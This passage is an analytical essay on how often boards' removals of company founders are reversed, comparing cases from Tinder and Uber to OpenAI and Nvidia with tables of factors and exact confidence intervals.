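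Rad's second departure was less clearly a removal. In December 2016 Match Group, the IAC subsidiary that owned Tinder, put its own chief executive, Greg Blatt, in charge of Tinder. Rad became Tinder's chairman and head of a new acquisitions unit, which the company presented as a change of role. In 2018 he and other early employees sued IAC and Match, alleging that the companies had installed Blatt to help lower the valuation on which the employees' stock options depended. The companies denied it and in 2021 agreed to pay $441 million to settle. If the allegation was true, the owners had a financial reason to replace Rad regardless of his performance.

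Sullivan's second term was the most ordinary. She worked for several years with a board that still included Dragas, whom the governor had reappointed, and left after eight years as president. Sullivan, Wu and Rad got their jobs back without gaining control of their boards. Demoulas, whose family gained control of his company's board, lasted the longest, but he lost the job once his sisters turned against him.

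## Comparing the cases: how many removals hold and what separates the reversals

Founders such as Altman, Huang, Wu and Rad attract attention because they came back, so their cases can't show how often removed founders return. A better starting point is a list of "founders who were fired from their own businesses" that World of Statistics, an account on X, posted on November 18, 2023. That was the day after Altman's dismissal, before anyone knew how the OpenAI case would end.

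### Correcting the list

Marketing Mind reprinted the first ten names: Altman, Jobs, Dorsey, Noah Glass of Twitter, Kalanick, Andrew Mason of Groupon, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, David Neeleman of the airline JetBlue, Rob Kalin of the online marketplace Etsy, and Dov Charney of the clothing company American Apparel.

The comparison excludes Altman because his is the case to predict. It also excludes Jobs, who was not Apple's chief executive in 1985, and Glass, who never ran Twitter, although Firmex's *5 famous founders ousted by their boards* credits him with assembling the team and naming the project "twttr".

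The other seven did lose the top job under pressure. Besides Dorsey and Kalanick, they are:

- Neeleman, who gave up the job in 2007 after an ice storm. JetBlue had cancelled about 1,700 flights and stranded more than 130,000 passengers, according to HuffPost's *George Zimmer's Firing From Men's Wearhouse*.
- Yang, who angered investors by resisting a $44 billion offer from Microsoft. He announced his departure in November 2008. NDTV's *From Sam Altman To Steve Jobs, 5 CEOs Who Were Fired* (2023) dates it to 2012, but that is when he left the board.
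- Kalin, whom Etsy replaced in 2011 with a former Yahoo executive he had helped to hire.
- Mason, whom Groupon's board fired in 2013 after several quarters of disappointing results.
- Charney, whose board moved against him in June 2014 over alleged misconduct.

Charney came closest to reversing his removal. He built up a stake of about 43% that summer with a hedge fund's help, but he had to let an inquiry decide whether he could return, and the company dismissed him for good in December. In January 2016 he lost his chance to take the company back, according to headlines in Fortune's *Dov Charney*. The hedge fund's support did not put him back in charge, although a rich backer should in theory help a dismissed founder.

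None of the seven was chief executive again within a year. Dorsey is the only one who ever got the job back.

### Three more lists

Seven cases are very few, and other writers made similar lists before they knew Altman would return. WatchMojo's *10 Founders FIRED From Their Own Businesses* has 14 entries and still describes OpenAI's situation as fluid. It adds three removals: Rad at Tinder; Aubrey McClendon, who left Chesapeake Energy in 2013 amid questions about his personal loans; and Binny Bansal, who left the Indian online retailer Flipkart in 2018 after an allegation of misconduct. It incorrectly dates Rad's return to 2014; he came back in August 2015.

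Two of WatchMojo's other entries are not removals of founder chief executives. Sandy Lerner co-founded Cisco but was not its chief executive in 1990. George Zimmer, the founder of the clothing chain Men's Wearhouse, had already handed over that job when the board dismissed him as executive chairman in 2013. John Schnatter's departure from Papa John's, another well-known case, doesn't qualify either. When he resigned as the pizza chain's chairman in July 2018, someone else had been chief executive for about half a year.

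The Secretariat's *Power Shift At The Top*, which also doesn't mention Altman's return, adds Neumann. The fourth list, which is older, comes from *Uber's CEO Resigned. Here's What Happened to Other Companies*, in which Shen (2017) followed up nine founders the week Kalanick resigned. Three of the nine are removals that the first three lists don't include: Martin Eberhard, who left Tesla's top job in 2007 at the board's request; Parker Conrad, whom the software company Zenefits forced out in 2016 over unlicensed insurance sales; and Tri Tran, whom the food delivery startup Munchery replaced in November 2016.

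Together the four lists contain 14 removals, with one quick reversal, at Tinder. (Marketing Mind's own article adds Elon Musk, who lost the top job at PayPal in 2000. Counting him would make it 1 in 15.)

Four more handovers on these lists, at BlackBerry, the clothing companies Nasty Gal and Bonobos, and the games maker Zynga, may have been the founders' own choice. Bonobos matters most because, if the board pushed out its founder, Andy Dunn, his case is a second quick reversal. Dunn handed over to a former Coach executive in 2015 and took the job back within months, saying the company still needed its founder. Shen lists him with founders who lost the job under pressure, but also writes that he had tried to step away. Mark Pincus also returned to Zynga, but after almost two years.

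### Nineteen removals compared

The table has the 14 removals from the lists, followed by five others: Williams, Wu, Altman, Huang and Rod Canion. Canion co-founded the computer maker Compaq, whose board replaced him in October 1991 after the company's first quarterly loss. Each founder appears once, although Wu and Rad later lost their jobs again.

"Against" means the main funder or the large investors wanted the founder out or had turned against him. "Successor ready" means the board had somebody other than a caretaker in place when it announced the change. A reason counts as checkable if outsiders could see the problem, such as heavy losses, or if the company described specific misconduct. A dash means the answer is unclear or, for staff support, that there is no known campaign.

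| Founder, company, year | Outcome | Founder's votes | Main funder | Organised staff support | Outside offer to staff | Successor ready | Checkable reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eberhard, Tesla, 2007 | Held | Minority | Against | – | None known | No | – |
| Neeleman, JetBlue, 2007 | Held | Minority | – | – | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Dorsey, Twitter, 2008 | Held (back after 7 years) | Minority | Against | – | None known | Yes | Yes |
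| Yang, Yahoo, 2008 | Held | About 4% | Against | – | None known | No | Yes |
| Kalin, Etsy, 2011 | Held | – | Against | – | None known | Yes | Partly |
| Mason, Groupon, 2013 | Held | Minority | Against | – | None known | No | Yes |
| McClendon, Chesapeake, 2013 | Held | Minority | Against | – | None known | No | Yes |
| Charney, American Apparel, 2014 | Held | About 27% | Against | Some rallies in 2015 | None known | No | Yes |
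| Rad, Tinder, 2014 | Back after 5 months | Minority | Against | – | None known | No | Partly |
| Conrad, Zenefits, 2016 | Held | – | – | – | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Tran, Munchery, 2016 | Held | – | – | – | None known | Yes | – |
| Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Held | 16%, plus board seats | Against | 7% signed | None known | No | Yes |
| Bansal, Flipkart, 2018 | Held | Minority | Against | – | None known | Yes | Partly |
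| Neumann, WeWork, 2019 | Held | Majority | Against | – | None known | No | Yes |
| Canion, Compaq, 1991 | Held | Minority | Against | About 150 protested | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Williams, Twitter, 2010 | Held | Minority | Against | – | None known | Yes | – |
| Wu, NVC Lighting, 2012 | Back after almost 8 months | Minority | Against | Strike | None known | Yes | No |
| Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Back after 5 days | None | For | 97% signed | Yes | No | No |
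| Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | Back after 11 days | 3.6% | No single one | About 18% signed (unverified) | None known | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Twitter's main funder in 2008 could be its venture capital investors or Evan Williams, whom Entrepreneur calls the main investor, but both wanted Dorsey out. The last column is the most subjective, because it is easy to find a good reason for a removal once it has held.

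### The rate and its uncertainty

With so few cases, the uncertainty matters more than the rate. An exact 95% interval excludes any true rate that would make the observed count too unlikely. If boards reversed 41% of removals, seven in a row would hold with probability 0.59⁷, or about 2.5%, so 41% is the upper limit for 0 reversals in 7 removals. The lower limit for 1 in 10 is the rate at which ten removals would produce at least one reversal only 2.5% of the time.

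| Cases counted | Quick reversals | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 41.0% |
| First list, with Jobs | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% to 36.9% |
| First list and WatchMojo's | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| All four lists | 1 of 14 | 7% | 0.2% to 33.9% |
| All four lists, outright dismissals only | 1 of 6 | 17% | 0.4% to 64.1% |
| All four lists, with the four doubtful handovers | 2 of 18 | 11% | 1.4% to 34.7% |
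| Founders with organised staff support, before OpenAI | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.6% to 80.6% |
| The same, with OpenAI and Nvidia | 3 of 6 | 50% | 11.8% to 88.2% |
| All 19 in the table of cases | 4 of 19 | 21% | 6.1% to 45.6% |

Counting forced resignations along with dismissals lowers the reversal rate from 17% to 7%, because all eight forced resignations held and the only reversal, Rad's, followed a dismissal. A lower rate is to be expected, since founders who agree to resign have often decided that they can't win. But reclassifying a single case would change either figure a good deal.

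On the evening of November 17, 2023, a sensible forecaster would have started estimating the chance of a reversal from cases like those on the four lists. An estimate of zero would have been too confident, even though the first list has no reversals. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary reversal and one imaginary removal that held, which gives 1 in 9 for the first list and 2 in 16 for all four. Any estimate from about 5% to 15% would have been defensible.

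By Monday the forecaster knew that nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened, in a letter, to leave. The relevant comparison was then with the four founders who had organised staff support, of whom one (Wu) returned. Two of the four cases were Uber and Compaq, where about 150 employees demonstrated for Canion, and neither involved a comparable threat. An estimate well above 25% would therefore have been reasonable, but the forecaster could not have derived it from a count of past cases. Including Demoulas and Sullivan, who also returned but were not founders, makes it three returns in six.

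Three years later, traders on Kalshi gave Huang a 9% chance of becoming Nvidia's next chief executive, close to the rate from the lists. His return doesn't prove them wrong, since a 9% chance comes up about one time in eleven. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian, Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2026) reports that the odds flipped only within minutes of Nvidia's announcement.

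### Which removals people remember

The intervals are valid only if the cases are a random sample of founder removals, which they are not, because people who compile lists remember famous companies. The management scholar Ethan Mollick told HuffPost that most founders don't last long enough "to be forced out dramatically". The typical removal very probably holds, and it happens at a little-known startup with no petition or press coverage.

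Reversals also make better stories, so people may remember them more often than removals that held. Suppose, hypothetically, that boards remove 1,000 founders and 20 return within a year, a true rate of 2%. If people remember half of the reversals but only one in twenty of the other removals, they will recall 10 reversals and 49 removals that held. The reversal rate among the cases they remember would be 17%, about eight times the true rate.

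This problem is severe in the last five rows of the table of cases. Wu, Altman and Huang are there because they returned, and they account for three of the four reversals, so the 21% reversal rate for the whole table is useless as a forecast. The four lists also miss some reversals, which lowers their rate. None of them includes Wu, perhaps because they were written in English about companies their readers knew. And if a board reverses itself quickly enough, people may not think of the founder as having lost the job. On balance, the reversal rate from the lists is more likely too high than too low.

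Boards also choose when to remove a founder. Marketplace's *No, companies don’t usually fire their founders* (2014) quotes Dave Logan, a management consultant, as saying that boards almost always wait until the situation is "intolerable". Founders usually own a lot of stock and have loyal colleagues, which makes boards hesitate. If boards mostly act when they expect to win, past removals can't show what would happen if boards acted more rashly.

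### Testing the predicted conditions

The theories suggested that a removal should hold more often if the board has a permanent successor ready. In the table, one of the nine removals with a successor ready was reversed, against three of the ten without. The difference is in the predicted direction, but a gap at least this large in that direction would appear about a third of the time if the four reversals were spread at random across the 19 cases. The exceptions are Wu, who returned although NVC already had a new chief executive, and the seven founders whose boards kept them out without a successor ready.

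Whether the board had a checkable reason separates the reversals better. Of the eleven removals with such a reason, all but Huang's held, while neither of the two without one did. Some of this difference may come from hindsight in coding the cases. The subject of the reason also matters. Neeleman, Mason and Neumann had run into trouble at the company itself, so an investor who accepted the board's reason would probably also want a new chief executive.

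Until Huang's case, removals of founders for misconduct had mostly held too, including those of Charney, Conrad and Bansal. Tian and two co-authors write that such departures follow "an altogether different script", and give examples such as Mark Hurd at Hewlett-Packard in 2010 and Harry Stonecipher at Boeing in 2005. Hurd and Stonecipher were hired managers, so the founders are the better comparison.

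The main funder's position shows the clearest pattern. In 14 cases the funder or large investors were against the founder, and two of those founders came back. Rad returned because the owner, IAC, was dissatisfied with his successor, and Wu because dealers and workers were hurting NVC. Altman, who also returned, was the only founder with the main funder on his side, so the table has only one case of a board opposing its main funder over a founder's removal.

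These cases hardly test the prediction about job offers. Only OpenAI's staff are known to have had an offer open to all of them, and the other three founders returned without such an offer to their staff.

Voting power helped these founders surprisingly little. Neumann had a majority and Kalanick could fill three board seats, yet neither returned, while Altman returned without any votes. Votes may still protect founders, since boards seldom try to remove one with a secure majority, so such founders rarely appear in the table. But investors could put pressure on Neumann and Kalanick by other means, and at OpenAI investors and staff put that kind of pressure on the board.

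A good record isn't enough to protect a founder either. The Week's *Why Men's Wearhouse's George Zimmer is a lot like Steve Jobs* recounts that the company dismissed Zimmer soon after reporting a 23% rise in quarterly profit, when its shares had gained 29% in a year. He was also the face and voice of its advertising. He was chairman and not chief executive, so the comparison is inexact, but he never got his job back.

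### Why one staff petition worked and another failed

Employees at both Uber and OpenAI asked for their founder back while the company had no permanent successor, but almost everything else differed. At Uber, about 7% of staff signed the request, and they made no threats. Large investors had forced Kalanick out, and the board could point to months of documented scandals. At OpenAI, 97% signed, and they threatened to leave and had somewhere to go. Its large investors wanted Altman back, and the board had explained his removal in one vague sentence.

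Nobody can say which difference decided the outcome, because there are only two cases and they differ in at least four ways. The differences probably also reinforced one another. For example, Microsoft made its offer because it wanted to keep working with Altman, and the offer made it less risky for employees to sign the letter.

The removal at Compaq held, as the theories would predict, which gives them a little support. The demonstration there was small, the board had already chosen Eckhard Pfeiffer to take over, and the chairman, Ben Rosen, had been one of the company's first investors.

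Nvidia is more useful because it resembles Uber on several points. The campaign for Huang counted more than 7,500 current employees among its signers by November 15, or about 18% of the staff, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). Signers reported their own jobs and nobody verified them, so the true share could be much lower. The letter asked the board to reinstate Huang during the investigation unless it could show that his departure was in Nvidia's interest. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* noted that some employees didn't want him back.

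Much like Uber, Nvidia had a modest petition, no offer to the staff and a specific reason for the removal, but its founder returned. The large differences were that many investors still wanted Huang and the president of the United States supported him. This suggests that powerful outsiders matter more than the number of signatures, though it is only one case and a very unusual one.

### Whether Nvidia fits the same account

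Most of the reversals fit one explanation, that a board gives way when somebody can do the company too much harm if the removal stands. At NVC, mainly the dealers had this power, and at OpenAI, the staff and Microsoft did. Nvidia fits this explanation only loosely.

No shareholder at Nvidia had the power that SoftBank had at WeWork. Huang was the largest individual shareholder but could not choose directors on his own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*). The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each held more than 7%, but Nvidia did not depend on either for new money.

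The damage from losing him was also hard to judge at first. The shares fell sharply at the open on the day he resigned, but by midday they were down only about 4%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Elon Musk argued that many of Huang's deals with suppliers were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that Nvidia would lose some of them. This is the kind of dependence Shleifer and Vishny meant when they wrote about executives who are costly to replace. But Musk was campaigning for Huang, and no supplier is known to have pulled out during those eleven days.

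Anyone who applied the account on November 12 would therefore have predicted that the removal would hold. The account fits the outcome only if "somebody" includes a government that can license exports, investigate the company and vouch for its founder. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by The Business Times, sees the episode as part of the Trump administration's habit of interfering in management decisions. Another law professor, Jeffrey Gordon, calls the pattern "Presidentialism" and thinks it is clearest when chief executives have close ties to Trump. If they are right, Huang's return depended heavily on who was president and is a poor guide to what will happen to other founders.

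Tinder doesn't fit this pattern. The owner reinstated Rad because it disliked his replacement and still had him on staff, not because anyone had made his removal too damaging to uphold.

### Whether Altman's return was an exception

*With his sudden return to OpenAI* (2023), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, treated Altman as an exception because most chief executives who return have been away for several years. Kalin Kolev, a researcher on the study of 167 returning chief executives, told NPR that nothing significant had changed at OpenAI in a few days. The best evidence for this reading is that none of the seven removals in the first list was quickly reversed. Before 2023, the fastest return by a founder in the table was Rad's, which took five months. The main evidence against it is that Virginia's board reinstated Sullivan after 16 days in 2012, and Huang has since come back after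 11. A return within days is rare, but it has now happened at three very different organizations.

Others think founders return fairly often. Shen wrote that it seemed "quite common" for startup boards to reject a founder and then decide they needed that founder after all. Weber's theory implies a stronger claim, that some founders have a personal hold over their followers that no successor can inherit. In *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO just days after rejecting his offer to return*, Huamani and Madhani (2026) compared Huang's return to Altman's, as another technology leader who came back quickly after an outpouring of support. Huang had said in January 2026 that there would "never be one like me". Jobs and Dorsey also came back, but after much longer absences.

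Charisma doesn't explain the reversals well, because some charismatic founders stayed out. Neumann had persuaded investors to value an office-rental company at $47 billion. Charney personified his company's racy style, according to Fortune's *A rogues gallery of troublesome chief executives* (2014). Kalanick's supporters started a petition within days. Anyone who calls Altman and Huang charismatic but not these three is probably judging charisma by the outcome.

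Writers often let a company's outcome shape how they describe its founder, without meaning to. The Secretariat's article describes Jobs as autocratic and abrasive but calls his vision integral to Apple's success, and reports that people blamed Neumann's eccentric style for WeWork's failure. If WeWork had recovered under Neumann, writers might now call the same eccentricity vision. In a fair test, people would rate each founder's charisma from descriptions published before the removal, without knowing how it ended. Even that would not separate charisma from a good record, since managers tend to find a chief executive more charismatic after good results.

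A narrower claim is that founders come back quickly only where staff or funders can make the removal too damaging to sustain. Of the theories, Hart and Moore's bargaining model is the closest to this claim. Tian and two co-authors credit an employee uprising with restoring Altman, and Logan's point about stock and loyal colleagues fits too. The claim explains failures as well as returns, since Kalanick, Neumann and Charney had their investors against them and little or no organised help from staff. It also explains better than a theory about founders' charisma why Demoulas and Sullivan returned, though neither was a founder.

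But this explanation can easily become circular, because we can say of any reversal that the removal must have been too damaging. To avoid this, we have to decide in advance what counts as too damaging. One possible rule is that a founder returns if the main funder openly backs the founder, or if staff or business partners can stop most of the company's work and threaten to do so. This rule gets Altman, Wu and the 15 founders who stayed out right, as far as anyone knows the facts, but gets Rad and Huang wrong. That is a good score, but the rule was drawn from these same cases, so it would surely do worse on new ones.

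The best evidence against the rule would be a board that kept its founder out for a year despite a revolt like OpenAI's, but the table has no such case. Such a standoff would be hard to miss at a large company, but a small startup could easily close after one without anybody writing about it.
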